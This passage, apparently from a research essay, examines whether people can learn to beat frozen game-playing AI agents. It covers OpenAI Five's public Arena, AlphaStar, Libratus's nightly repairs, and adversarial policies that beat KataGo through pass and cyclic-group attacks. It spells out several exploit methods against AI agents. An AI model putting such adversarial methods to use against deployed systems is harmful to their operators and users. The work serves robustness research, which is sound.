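| Generals.io | Mithraaaa | 256 | 189–67–0 |
| Generals.io | shimatetsu | 50 | 32–18–0 |

The agents won every series, but an overall score can hide a human player's improvement during a series. If a draw counts as half a win, Niemeijer scored 15% in the Stratego match. The difference between his scores in the first ten games and the last ten would have a standard error of about 12 percentage points. If his underlying score had risen from 5% to 25%, a one-sided 95% test would have missed the improvement about half the time. The same problem affects the twenty games of Fog of War chess.

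In Barrage, Niemeijer's score fell from 45% in the first series to 33% in the second. By then he had played 50 games against the program, and both versions used the same network to arrange their pieces, so some of what he had learned should still have applied. The drop is only about 1.3 standard errors, which is weak evidence that search lowered his score by more than any benefit from his experience.

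The Generals.io records are longer and allow a comparison over time. During the two months on the ladder, the agent won 209 games and lost 82 against Mithraaaa and shimatetsu combined, a win rate of 72%. Between then and 20 September, the same version won 12 games and lost 3 against them. If its true win rate against them had fallen to 60%, it would have had about a 9% chance of winning at least 12 of those 15 games, but 15 games are too few to rule out a smaller drop. None of the 21 human opponents who played the agent at least ten times during the two months finished ahead of it.

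The ladder's weekly standings also show no decline. The agent was first in all ten weeks, and its average lead over the best other player grew from 6 rating points in the first five weeks to 15 in the last five. The larger lead isn't evidence that people got worse at playing against it, because the site's rating is a conservative estimate that rises as a player completes more games, and a new season began halfway through.

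In the tests by Straka and colleagues, the map changed between games, much as in the second Capture the Flag test, so a route that worked in one game was of little use in the next. Players could still have learned the agent's general habits, such as when it tends to attack, and they could study public recordings of its games. Over 256 games, Mithraaaa apparently found no way to overcome the agent's advantage.

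Random choices make a policy's habits slower to learn and less useful to an opponent. Ataraxos draws a new arrangement of its pieces at random for every game of Stratego, and it surrounds its flag with bombs about two-thirds of the time. Even if Niemeijer had seen the full arrangement after each of the 20 games, his estimate of that frequency would typically have been off by about 10 percentage points. Knowing the exact frequency would still have left him unsure where the flag was in the next game.

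Obscuro uses randomness more sparingly. Zhang and Sandholm write that a strong player of Fog of War chess must randomize somewhat, but their program never chooses among more than three moves, and it randomizes only when its calculations suggest it is safe. Its moves may vary somewhat more than this implies, because on each turn it analyses a random sample of the positions that could be on the board. In their tests, the limit on randomness significantly affected the program's performance. The limit could also make its play easier for an opponent to learn over hundreds of games, but a two-day match is too short to show whether it does.

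## Agents opened to the public and programs handed over in advance

Twenty games over two days give an opponent little time to find a weakness. Some developers have let opponents study their programs far more, either by letting anyone play a frozen agent or by giving a human champion a copy of the program before a match.

### The bot that Sumail called unbeatable

In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base. Each player controls one hero, while computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march along three lanes guarded by towers. People also play one on one, where the first player to kill the other's hero twice or destroy a tower wins. In 2017 OpenAI trained a bot for the one-on-one game by self-play and took it to The International, the game's world championship.

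OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) reports that on 7 August the bot won eight of nine games against three strong players, who all agreed that Sumail, a top one-on-one player, would figure out how to beat it. On 9 August it beat another leading professional, Arteezy, 10–0, and he also thought Sumail could beat it. The next day it beat Sumail 6–0, and he called it unbeatable.

Six games are too few to show that, because a player with a 39% chance of winning each game would still lose six in a row about 5% of the time. Sumail also played the previous day's version and won two of three games.

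OpenAI let other people at the championship play the bot and try to beat it any way they could. In over 1,000 games, these players found three kinds of attack that worked.

The strangest tactic was to lead the bot's creeps away. A player went behind the bot's outer towers just as a new wave of creeps appeared, got them to chase him, and repeated this with each new wave. Dozens of creeps ended up following him around the map, and the bot's tower gradually wore down and fell. Other players bought two items, an orb of venom and a wind lace, which made them much faster than the bot at the start and let them quickly get the first of the two kills they needed. Several highly rated players also killed the bot early by landing three to five "razes", a damage spell, in a short time. This may not be specific to the bot, since that many razes would hurt anyone. One player tried to distract the bot with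 a rush of couriers, the animals that deliver items, but that failed.

OpenAI didn't say how many of the 1,000 games people won or which day's version they played, so there is no win rate to compare with the professionals' results.

The trick with the two items suggests that people beat the bot partly by buying combinations it had never faced. During training, it used only a few dozen sets of purchases that OpenAI had approved. Pajkatt, the only player to win a game on 7 August, bought a healing item called a magic wand unusually early, lured the bot into a fight and then healed himself. OpenAI added this purchase to the approved list before further training, and expected similar fixes to work for the public's exploits. But for the five-a-side game, it thought it would need a system that could handle situations unlike any in its training.

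### OpenAI Five meets the public

OpenAI Five plays Dota 2, a five-a-side game, using five copies of one neural network, one for each hero on its team. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe its policy as a function from everything observed so far in a game to a probability for each action. The agent therefore has memory within a game and draws its actions at random according to those probabilities. It played a restricted form of Dota 2 with 17 of the 117 heroes. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0.

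OpenAI (2019) then announced a public trial called Arena, to find out how far people could exploit the agent and whether they could beat it reliably. The trial ran for about 78 hours, from the evening of 18 April to the end of 21 April. Berner and colleagues report that 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games. OpenAI Five won 7,215 of them, or 99.4%, and lost 42 games to 29 teams.

The policy that people played in Arena was almost certainly frozen, although OpenAI Five's training run didn't end until 22 April, the day after the event closed. During the event, an OpenAI developer posting on Reddit as nadipity relayed a colleague's explanation. The colleague, David Farhi, said that the team had exported a frozen copy a few days earlier and that this copy learned nothing from Arena games. Training continued separately, but the team would "probably" not replace the copy, because the improvement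 would be too small to justify the technical risk. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* also reports that everyone faced the same version. If the team did replace the copy, people faced one frozen policy followed by another.

### What a 99.4% win rate hides

OpenAI Five's 7,215 wins include 3,140 games that people abandoned. Players often quit when they were losing, and some left as soon as the two sides had chosen their heroes. Berner and colleagues count all of these games as wins, although a few players probably left for technical or personal reasons.

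The agent lost 42 of 4,117 games, or 1.02%, if abandoned games are left out, and 0.58% if they are counted as wins for the agent. The higher figure overstates how well the humans did, because people were more likely to quit games that were going badly. The lower one is right only if they would have lost every game they quit. If abandoned games were at least as hard for humans to win as the others, the agent's loss rate without any quitting would have been between the two.

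Quitting can also be part of an exploit. A team that knows how to win with a particular choice of heroes can leave whenever it doesn't get them, losing only a few minutes. Quitting ten games and then winning one would count as a 9% win rate, even though the team won the only game it finished.

A more serious problem is that people who barely tried account for most of the average. Teams played 2.3 games each on average. A hundred teams that lose twice and leave add 200 wins to the agent's record but reveal little about what a persistent opponent could do.

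GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports a 24% win rate for teams that won at least once. This is a biased estimate of the success rate of teams that worked out how to play against the agent, because a team had to win to be included. For example, if several equally good teams each played once, only the winners would be counted, each with a rate of 100%.

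The size of the bias is easy to work out. Suppose every team has the same chance *p* of winning each game and plays *n* games. The average win rate among teams that win at least once is then

*p* / (1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ).

With *p* at 0.58% and *n* at 4, this comes to 25%. So a large group of equally weak teams could have produced almost exactly the reported figure without any of them learning.

A fairer method counts only the games each team played after its first win, since that win is what selected the team. The 29 teams won 42 games, 13 of them after their first win. If GamesBeat's 24% is the win rate across all these teams' games, they played about 175 games. Excluding the 29 first wins leaves at most 146 later games, so the teams won at least about 9% of them.

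| Measure | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human wins, all games | 42 of 7,257 | 0.58% |
| Human wins, without abandoned games | 42 of 4,117 | 1.02% |
| Teams with at least one win | 29 of 3,193 | 0.91% |
| Wins after a team's first win | 13 of at most about 146 | at least about 9% |

That 9% is about fifteen times the overall rate, but part of the difference reflects skill the teams had before Arena began. GamesBeat reports that the 115 people who beat the agent had an average matchmaking rating of 6,500. OpenAI wrote in 2017 that 58% of Dota 2 players were rated below 3,000. Strong teams would win more of their later games even if they learned nothing about the agent.

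One team accounts for most of the repeat wins. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) credits it with ten victories, nine of them repeats. The other 28 teams therefore had just four repeat wins between them, and at least 24 of them won exactly once. (Engadget also reports that three other teams each won three games in a row. That would take six repeat wins, which doesn't fit the totals from Berner and colleagues.)

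The public as a whole also did not clearly improve during the event. The first human win came in game 459, about six hours after Arena opened, according to GamesBeat. WIN.gg reports that three teams won in the first 1,000 games. The other 26 winning teams first won during the remaining 6,257 games, or about 4.2 per thousand. With so few winning teams, the rise from 3 to 4.2 per thousand could easily be chance.

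### How one team won ten games

According to ONE Esports, a gaming news site, the ten wins came in a row, which makes luck an unlikely explanation. Even a team with a 50% chance of winning each game would win ten in a row less than once in a thousand attempts. A team would need to win about 93% of its games to have a 50% chance of such a streak.

The team avoided the large fights in which OpenAI Five was strongest. ONE Esports describes a method called split-pushing, in which players attack along a lane and avoid fighting the other team. The human players also killed the agent's creeps before they could reach the humans' base. This made the base harder for the agent's heroes to destroy, because buildings in Dota 2 are much harder to damage when no enemy creeps are nearby.

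The players also used invisibility to escape ambushes and to attack buildings before running away. They bought items that do extra damage to buildings. Once they had exposed the Ancient, the building a team must destroy to win, OpenAI Five was slow to defend it, and the players quickly destroyed it.

The method fits what is known about OpenAI Five's training. The agent played 80% of its training games against its latest version and the rest against older ones. Berner and colleagues write that the agent relied heavily on large group battles, so most of its practice opponents probably did too. Early in training, it often fell behind when the other team avoided fights. The final version was much better at gathering resources when it was losing, but opponents who refused to fight may still have been rare in its training.

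The agent's weakness against invisible players probably came from placing wards badly. Wards are items that reveal parts of the map and some invisible heroes. In nadipity's Reddit session, another developer wrote that the agent had turned out much worse at placing them than the team had expected.

After OG lost 2–0, its player N0tail said in an interview, quoted on Irpan's blog, that his team would certainly win at least one game out of five. Over fifty games, he expected OG to win "very very reliably". He thought the agent had exploitable flaws in how it handled vision, meaning which parts of the map each side can see. OG never played the fifty games, but the ten-win team's use of invisibility supports his diagnosis.

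Greg Brockman of OpenAI viewed the trial more favourably. He told GamesBeat that the Dota community had worked together to catalogue the agent's weaknesses, but nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works against hand-written bots. The other 28 teams had only four repeat wins among them, which partly supports his view. If the ten-win team's method had been easy to copy, and other teams had learned it in time, there should have been many more.

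Players in Arena may not have had enough time to learn how to beat OpenAI Five. They spent an average of two and a half hours against it, less than half the six hours that two professional testers needed to beat DeepMind's Capture the Flag agents consistently. Most people couldn't beat OpenAI Five within four days, though at least one team did so repeatedly. The results don't show how many teams could have learned that team's method in a month.

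### AlphaStar in exhibitions and on the ladder

DeepMind's AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, a war game in which players gather resources, build armies and see only the parts of the map near their own forces. In private matches in December 2018, it won all ten games against two professionals, TLO and MaNa, who each faced a different agent in every game. MaNa won a live exhibition game in January 2019 against a new version that had to move a camera around the map as people do. The earlier agents could see all the visible parts of the map at once.

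Changing agents makes it harder for opponents to learn from one game to the next. Choosing an agent at random from a fixed pool before each game is still a single frozen policy, but it can be much safer than using any one member of the pool. A pool with an always-rock agent, an always-paper agent and an always-scissors agent is unbeatable on average over a single throw, although each agent alone is completely exploitable.

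This protection weakens if the same agent plays throughout a longer match. After one throw, an opponent who knows the pool can tell which agent it is and win every throw that follows. A StarCraft II player can likewise send scouts to find out what the other side is building. But he can recognise an agent only if he has faced it or something like it before. MaNa played each of his first five opponents once, so his private series gives little evidence of what he could have learned from five games against one agent.

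His live win isn't clear evidence of learning either. He had gained experience from the earlier series, but the agent had changed too, and the new camera may have made it weaker. One game isn't enough to tell these explanations apart or to rule out luck.

Later in 2019, DeepMind had AlphaStar play anonymously on the game's public ladder, which matches players of similar strength. It reached Grandmaster, the highest league, in August. Anonymity made this a good test of general skill, because people played as they normally would and nobody joined just to exploit the agent's weaknesses.

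But anonymity also denies people most of what they need to exploit a frozen policy. Players who don't know that two accounts belong to the same agent can't combine their results against them. They can't seek a rematch to check whether a trick works twice, and, like the people who played DeepNash online, they don't know that the agent's strategy is fixed. A ladder record estimates *u(x, ȳ)*, the agent's average payoff when *ȳ* is the mix of strategies that ladder players already use. Exploitability depends on the *y* that is worst for the agent, and anonymity makes it much harder for players to move from *ȳ* towards it.

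### Chess programs in the opponent's hands

Chess organisers have sometimes instead given the human a private copy of the program. Before Vladimir Kramnik's match against Deep Fritz, a chess website associated with Garry Kasparov questioned whether such terms were fair to the program. *BrainsinBahrain website replies to Kasparovchess website questions* (Laight, 2001) reposted the organisers' answers. Kramnik's assistant, the grandmaster Miguel Illescas, had received a copy in August 2001, and the final version was due to follow in September. The match was planned for that autumn but took place in October 2002, so some of the terms may have changed.

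The organisers wanted Kramnik to face the same program he had practised against. The arbiter would give it a set of test positions and require an explanation if its answers differed from those it gave before the match. Between games, the programmers could change only the opening book, a stored collection of early moves. They could make the program prefer a different line already in the book and add up to ten ply of new analysis, where a ply is a single move by one side.

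The Kasparov site asked what would stop Kramnik from finding hundreds of winning games at home and repeating eight of them in the match. The organisers replied that the programmers could choose a different opening each time, so a prepared win might work once but would give him no advantage in the other seven games.

That answer assumes that Kramnik prepares only one win. If the program chooses at random among 20 openings and he has prepared a win against 5 of them, he can expect two prepared wins over eight games. If the programmers drop any opening in which the program has just lost, he can't repeat that win, but he can still use the other four. Changing the opening book also doesn't change how the program evaluates positions later in the game. If it evaluates a certain kind of position wrongly, an opponent who has learned this at home can aim for that kind of position from many openings.

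Deep Fritz was to run on an eight-processor machine, but Kramnik could still practise against it on a slower one. The organisers pointed out that he could compensate by giving the program more time per move. With one similar processor, it would need up to about eight times as long, which was inconvenient but feasible for Kramnik, who had months to prepare and could win a million dollars.

Kramnik led 3–1 after four games, but the match ended 4–4, with two wins each and four draws. The early lead fits with his preparation having helped, but he scored only one point in the last four games, so the preparation didn't give him a reliable way to win. Eight games are too few to measure its effect. With results spread like these, luck typically moves a player's total by about one point, so a score of 4 is plausible for a player whose expected total is anywhere from 2 to 6. Nobody played a comparison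 match in which Kramnik had no copy of the program.

Kasparov's own match against Deep Junior in 2003 had very different rules. ChessBase's *Man vs Computer* (2003) prints them in full.

| | Kramnik–Deep Fritz (terms of September 2001) | Kasparov–Deep Junior (2003) |
|---|---|---|
| Advance copy | The final version, checked with test positions | The version from its latest official competition or from six months before the match, whichever was newer |
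| Changes between games | Limited changes to the opening book | Any changes |

Kasparov could study how an earlier version of Deep Junior played, but he couldn't be sure that the program he met would play the same way. Its programmers could change it after each game, although they couldn't alter its settings during one. He was therefore playing against the program and its developers together, and the policy was frozen only during each game.

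The machine's operator could resign for it, accept a draw, or offer one if the machine's evaluation was close to even, and he could ask teammates for advice about draws. After each game, the arbiter received the program's log and a copy of the exact version used, but had to keep both confidential. Officials could therefore check what the program had done without giving Kasparov an up-to-date copy to study.

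The match ended 3–3, so both champions drew their matches. One had a copy of almost the same program he would face, and the other had an older copy. The programs, players and numbers of games also differed, so the two draws don't rule out that the terms mattered.

### Did people win because of how the agents were trained?

Brown and Sandholm suggested that people learned to beat the Dota 2 and StarCraft II agents because the training methods weren't guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium. They treated five-a-side Dota 2 as a two-player zero-sum game, since teammates want the same thing and can communicate freely. On that view, an exact equilibrium policy would have been safe against every team in Arena, at least on average.

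OpenAI Five won 99.4% of its games against the public, but it was far from an equilibrium. After Arena, Berner and colleagues trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch with about a fifth as much computing power. Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, although it hadn't been trained to beat that agent. If a win counts as +1, a loss as −1 and the two sides of the map as equal, OpenAI Five therefore had an exploitability of at least 0.96, where the maximum is 1.

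Its training method is one possible reason. Berner and colleagues compare their method to fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly responds to the average of the opponent's past strategies, but they kept the latest policy instead of an average. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that always responds to its latest policy goes from rock to paper, then to scissors and back to rock. Its average over each full cycle is an equilibrium, but an opponent can beat whichever policy it stops on every time. Playing a fifth of the training games against older versions probably reduced this problem in Dota 2, but it doesn't guarantee that the final policy is safe from exploitation.

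However, the lack of a guarantee doesn't explain much on its own. Cepheus was almost unbeatable even though it also kept the latest policies from its training. By contrast, poker programs built by solving simplified games could lose heavily in the full game.

The Dota 2 agents had a similar problem, because the game they trained on differed from the real one. The one-on-one bot had practised only with purchases OpenAI had approved. In OpenAI Five, fixed scripts controlled the courier and chose the order in which heroes bought items. ONE Esports quotes Brockman as calling the scripted parts "a clear weakness that won't change with training", though he added that the agent could still learn to handle invisibility. In the Reddit session, a player pointed out that the agent couldn't see where certain area spells had landed, and a developer agreed that the team had missed some information available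 in the game.

Humans may have won some of the games simply because the agent hadn't trained for long enough. OpenAI Five lost to two professional teams at The International in 2018, then beat OG the following April. OpenAI attributes the change to eight times as much training compute. The 2018 defeats came in single games, which gave those teams little chance to learn from repeated play, so too little training explains them better than humans gradually finding the agent's weaknesses. But more training for strength doesn't necessarily remove an exploit, and the ten-win team beat the version with the extra training.

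Some human wins may also reflect general skill that people picked up from the bots. OpenAI reports that one of its testers learned a strategy from the one-on-one bot and surprised Arteezy with it when the two played each other. The creep-pulling trick is harder to explain this way, because it depends on an opponent that lets the same thing happen wave after wave.

The case for Brown and Sandholm's July 2019 suggestion is weaker for StarCraft II. When they published it, AlphaStar's best-known defeat by a professional was MaNa's single live win against a changed agent. They cite DeepMind's January account, and the version that later reached Grandmaster came from a training system designed to avoid cycles like the one in rock-paper-scissors. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) explains that this system trained a league that included main agents and "exploiters", and chose opponents based on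 how often they won rather than equally often.

It is difficult to tell whether this made AlphaStar hard to exploit. *TStarBot-X* (2020), which describes another StarCraft II agent, notes that the exploiters aimed at AlphaStar's main agent could rarely keep up with it as training went on. This could mean that the main agent had few weaknesses left, or that the exploiters were poor at finding them. *TStarBot-X* takes the second view and argues that the computing power would have been better used elsewhere. Its own exploiters, which started from a variety of models trained on human games, stayed competitive with its main agent throughout. That was a different agent, so the result doesn't prove that AlphaStar had similar weaknesses, but it shows that how exploitable an agent appears can depend heavily on the exploiters used to test it.

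## Repairing an agent between sessions

OpenAI repaired its one-on-one Dota 2 bot between sessions by adding a winning opponent's item purchase to the bot's training. A repaired agent stays frozen until its next version, so a trick that beats it in the morning will still work that afternoon, but opponents can't count on it the next day.

Developers who repair an agent between sessions can test the new policy before they release it. An agent that learns during play changes its policy as results come in, usually before anyone has checked the new version. However, a repair between sessions takes effect later, and the agent can keep losing to the same exploit until then. A poker agent that loses 100 mbb/game (0.1 big blinds per hand) to an exploit loses 600 big blinds if the repair comes after 6,000 hands, and 12,000 big blinds if it comes after 120,000 hands.

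### One exploit or a whole class

A repair can defeat the opponent who prompted it but leave the agent just as exploitable. Suppose the developers of the 36/32/32 player notice that always throwing paper beats it, so they change it to throw rock 32% of the time, paper 32% and scissors 36%. Always throwing paper now loses 0.04 per throw, but always throwing rock wins 0.04, as much as paper used to win. Changing the policy to equal thirds would have stopped both exploits, but a test against the original paper-thrower wouldn't have shown that this repair was better.

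A repaired policy *x′* closes an exploit *y*₁ if *u(x′, y*₁*)* ≥ *v\**, and it closes a class of exploits *Y* if this holds for every *y* in *Y*. If *Y* contains every possible policy, closing *Y* requires an exact equilibrium policy, which is infeasible in large games. Developers therefore usually try to close a smaller class, such as every exploit that uses a certain bet size.

KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, has had repairs of both kinds. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. A player captures an opponent's group of connected stones by filling all the empty points next to it, called its liberties. A ladder is a basic tactic in which one player chases a group across the board and each side has only one sensible move at a time. The outcome can depend on a stone dozens of moves away, and neural networks often predict it wrongly.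 According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's developers added a hand-written ladder calculation that supplies its results to the network. The calculation doesn't depend on which ladders were in the network's training data, so it addresses ladders in general.

KataGo also misplayed some very complicated openings, and its developers added a large collection of variations to its training. That repair covers those variations, and similar ones to the extent that the network generalizes. Both repairs required somebody to know about the weakness first.

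### How Libratus changed overnight

The best-known repairs between sessions took place during a poker match. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) describes Libratus, a program for two-player no-limit hold'em that played 120,000 hands over 20 days in January 2017 against four professionals who specialised in this game. The professionals pooled their notes between sessions, so all four could exploit a weakness the day after one of them found it. Their pay gave them a reason not to share, because each was guaranteed only $20,000 and they divided another $120,000 according to how much better each did than the worst of the four.

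Libratus's weaknesses came partly from the simplified game its developers had solved. Players could bet any whole number of dollars up to the $20,000 they started each hand with, but the simplified game included only some of these sizes. When an opponent bet any other amount in the first two betting rounds, Libratus usually treated it as a nearby size from the simplified game.

A simplified example shows how an opponent can exploit rounding. The pot holds $100, no more cards are to come, and the opponent bets $150 with a worthless hand. If the program folds 60% of the time, the bluff breaks even, because 0.6 × $100 equals 0.4 × $150. A program that rounds the bet up to $200 folds two-thirds of the time, since that is the break-even rate for a $200 bet. The bluffer then earns

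⅔ × $100 − ⅓ × $150 ≈ $16.67

every time. If the program rounds down to $100 instead, it folds only half the time. Bluffing then loses money, but an opponent with a strong hand gets paid more often than they should.

The rounding errors in Libratus were smaller than this because its model included many bet sizes for the early rounds, but human opponents could still look for gaps between those sizes. Each day, Libratus picked several first-round bet sizes that the four professionals had used often and that were far from any size in its model. It computed responses to them overnight. By morning, some of these calculations had converged enough to use, and Libratus added those bet sizes and responses to its strategy.

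Brown and Sandholm call these fixes universal, meaning that they work against every opponent. The professionals' bets determined where Libratus computed new responses, but it computed them by solving the game, not by modelling the professionals' mistakes. The responses were meant to hold up whichever hands the professionals bet with.

When Libratus calculated a response to a new bet size overnight, it usually let the simulated opponent choose between that bet and a standard one. The simulated opponent could then save the new bet for the hands that suited it best, as a real opponent would. Without the standard bet, the calculation assumed that the opponent made the new bet with every hand. Libratus also calculated some responses this way, but used them only if an opponent made that bet most of the time. Brown and Sandholm describe these responses as riskier and even exploitative, and they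 were less general than the others.

Each overnight fix covered a class of exploits, since it applied to any hand an opponent might hold when making that bet, but it left gaps at other bet sizes. The professionals could have switched sizes every morning to keep the repairs a day behind, though this would mainly have wasted Libratus's computing time. They couldn't easily have trained it to play badly, because it didn't use the results of their bets to compute its new responses.

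### How much the nightly repairs helped

Libratus won by 147 mbb/game, or about 17,600 big blinds in total, and beat each of the four professionals individually. Its lead narrowed around day six and then grew again. An obvious explanation is that the professionals had found weaknesses by day six and the repairs then removed them.

Luck could easily have produced the same pattern. Brown and Sandholm's significance level implies a standard error of about 40 mbb/game for the whole match and about 180 for a single day of 6,000 hands. A program with a constant expected win rate of 147 mbb/game, with no repairs and no human learning, would therefore have lost on about one day in five.

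As with Pluribus, comparing early and late hands doesn't help much, because even an improvement of 140 mbb/game after day six would be hard to distinguish from luck. Choosing day six because the lead had narrowed by then would also make the later hands look better.

None of Brown and Sandholm's experiments isolates the effect of the nightly repairs. That would have required a second 20-day match against an unrepaired copy of Libratus. Before playing the professionals, the unrepaired program had already beaten Baby Tartanian8, the leading earlier program, by 63 ± 28 mbb/game. During the match, Libratus also varied its bet sizes from hand to hand in the later betting rounds, which forced the professionals to keep adjusting. They might have lost by a similar margin without the repairs.

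The strongest evidence that unexpected bets mattered comes from a much smaller poker game with three bet sizes. Brown and Sandholm gave a program a model of the game with only two of those sizes and calculated how much a perfect opponent could win by using the third.

| How the program answered the missing bet | Exploitability (mbb/game) |
|---|---|
| Rounded it to a size in the model | 1,465 |
| Solved the rest of the hand during play, without a safeguard | 148 |
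| Solved the rest of the hand during play, with a safeguard | 119 |

The safeguard works much like the alternative bet in the overnight calculations. For each hand the opponent might hold, the program estimates what that hand would earn under its existing strategy. It then looks for a reply that gives the opponent as little reason as possible to prefer the unexpected bet. Without the safeguard, the program assumes that the opponent has played as its existing strategy predicts, so an opponent can exploit it by playing differently. In a separate test on another small game, solving the final round without a safeguard raised exploitability from 41 to 397 mbb/game, while solving it with one lowered exploitability to 10.

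Libratus used the safeguarded method in the later betting rounds. Because the method is a form of search, it is part of the frozen policy rather than a repair. The drop from 1,465 to 119 therefore shows how dangerous rounding can be, but it doesn't measure the effect of the overnight fixes. Those fixes dealt with early rounds, where Libratus's model already had many bet sizes and less rounding error to remove.

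### Two attacks on a frozen Go program

Go provides a clearer test of repairs because researchers trained new attackers after the repairs were in place. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes the first attacks, which targeted a frozen KataGo network from 2022. The attacking program trained in games against KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

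The first attacker was trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the scoring rules KataGo used, an area doesn't count for a player while enemy stones remain in it. The attacker left a few stones scattered through KataGo's area. KataGo passed without removing them, and the attacker passed too and won. KataGo lost this way in 247 of 250 sampled games. After its last move, it estimated that it was ahead by 134.5 points on average.

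The repair was a rule that let KataGo pass only when passing could no longer affect the result. The attacker then lost all 1,000 test games, and KataGo played about as well as before. The rule blocked every exploit that relied on KataGo passing too early. It also made KataGo play on in games that were clearly decided, which annoys human opponents, and it introduced a new vulnerability.

The researchers trained another attacker against the repaired program, and it found a more serious weakness. This attacker beat KataGo in 95.7% of games with the passing rule and 97.3% without it, even though KataGo searched 4,096 positions, or "visits", before each move. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that KataGo already plays at a superhuman level with 64 visits. The weakness had existed before the repair, but the first attacker had found an easier one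 to exploit.

In the new attack, the attacker first builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The attacker then gradually surrounds the ring from outside, which took more than 100 moves in one game the researchers analysed. Finally, it cuts off the ring's escape and captures the ring, along with a large part of the board. Such a ring is called a cyclic group, so this became known as the cyclic attack.

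KataGo usually rated its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. A person who had played Go for a few months might have seen how to save the ring. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested that the network passes information about liberties from stone to stone and counts the same liberties repeatedly around a ring, so the group appears much safer than it is. The researchers found some support for this by changing single stones to break a ring. The score and the best moves hardly changed, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

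Extra search helped but did not stop the attack. The attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits in each of five positions where it had missed its last chance to win, and it still chose a losing move every time.

### From the attacker's games to a human player

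The attacker is a poor Go player. A novice on the research team beat it playing either colour. The team let the public play it on the KGS Go server for a month, and after more than 2,300 games its rank was around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. Its success against KataGo therefore came from a specific exploit rather than general skill.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and learned to use the cyclic attack without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a custom version of KataGo unconnected with the team and then the strongest program available on KGS. Because he played only 15 games, his true win rate could have been as low as 68%, but even that would be extraordinary against a superhuman program. He also won after giving it nine free stones at the start, though a human professional with that advantage would almost never lose.

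The exploit worked on programs the attacker had never played. The attacker won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, although its search was still predicting KataGo's moves. People could transfer the exploit more easily because they understood the idea and could adjust to the program's moves. Pelrine beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, and other players used the cyclic attack against ELF OpenGo, Sai and Tencent's FineArt. FineArt's code isn't public, so keeping a program's code private gave little protection once someone had found the exploit in a similar program.

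One could object that a computer found the exploit, so none of this shows people learning to beat a frozen agent. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts used it for practice and analysis, but as far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited this weakness before. The attacker needed 2,223 GPU-days of training (one GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day), far more practice than any person could get.

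The objection is right about how the exploit was discovered. People apparently didn't find it in three years of play, so a frozen policy can seem safe for a long time while having a weakness that a child could be taught to use. But people who face a frozen agent can use computers to study it, and only one team has to run the search. Pelrine then learned the exploit from game records, as a chess player learns an opening, and others learned it from published games. Online players later found new kinds of cyclic position themselves, and Tseng and colleagues report that KataGo's developer added these to its training. The case is therefore weak evidence about how quickly people find exploits unaided, but it shows that they can learn and extend one that a computer has found.

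### Training on the attacked positions

In mid-December 2022, Wu began repairing the weakness. He selected positions from the attacker's games and had about 0.08% of KataGo's practice games start from them. He included contrasting examples, such as the same ring with different numbers of liberties. That share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as other players contributed positions.

By May 2023, repairs to KataGo had cut the original attacker's win rate from 97% to zero in 400 games when KataGo used search. After another 1,155 GPU-days of training against the repaired networks, the same attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. It still won by capturing rings, but it now built them at the side of the board instead of in the corner.

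Tseng and colleagues then trained a new cyclic attacker that won 65% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. In February 2024 Wu added positions from their new attacks to KataGo's training. Tseng's team then trained another attacker, which won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits. Its rings were larger and more oblong than the original ones, but a person would see little difference in how to defend against them.

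A related difficulty is that cyclic positions can be built in many ways. The ring can be large or small, and the group inside it may be alive or dead. The ring may have safe space of its own or be racing to capture the stones around it. Eight such yes-or-no features would allow 256 combinations. Rings are rare in ordinary practice games, so the network trains on few of these combinations unless somebody supplies them. Each attacker settles on one or two that work and has no reason to look for the rest.

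Libratus's overnight fixes could cover a whole class of weaknesses while KataGo's did not, partly because Libratus had a method for solving a new bet size against all the hands an opponent might hold. KataGo was trained on example positions and had to generalize from them. The comparison is a little unfair to KataGo, though, because Brown and Sandholm don't report training an attacker against the repaired Libratus, which is the test that KataGo's fixes failed.

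Tseng and colleagues also found an exploit that didn't involve rings, which they call the gift attack. KataGo lets the attacker capture two stones, as if it could then capture one back. Most versions of Go have a rule against repeating an earlier board position, and the attacker arranges the stones so that this rule forbids the recapture. One of the attacker's groups, which had seemed lost, then survives. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but it worked less well when KataGo searched more. KataGo had trained with the repetition rule, but the rule so rarely affects the best move that the network may have learned to ignore it.

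### Other ways to repair a Go program

Tseng and colleagues tried to prepare KataGo for new attacks through nine rounds of training. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the repaired KataGo. About 18% of KataGo's games in each round were against the attacker, and the rest were ordinary practice games. The repaired versions usually beat the attacker they had trained against and all earlier ones, as long as they used at least 16 visits.

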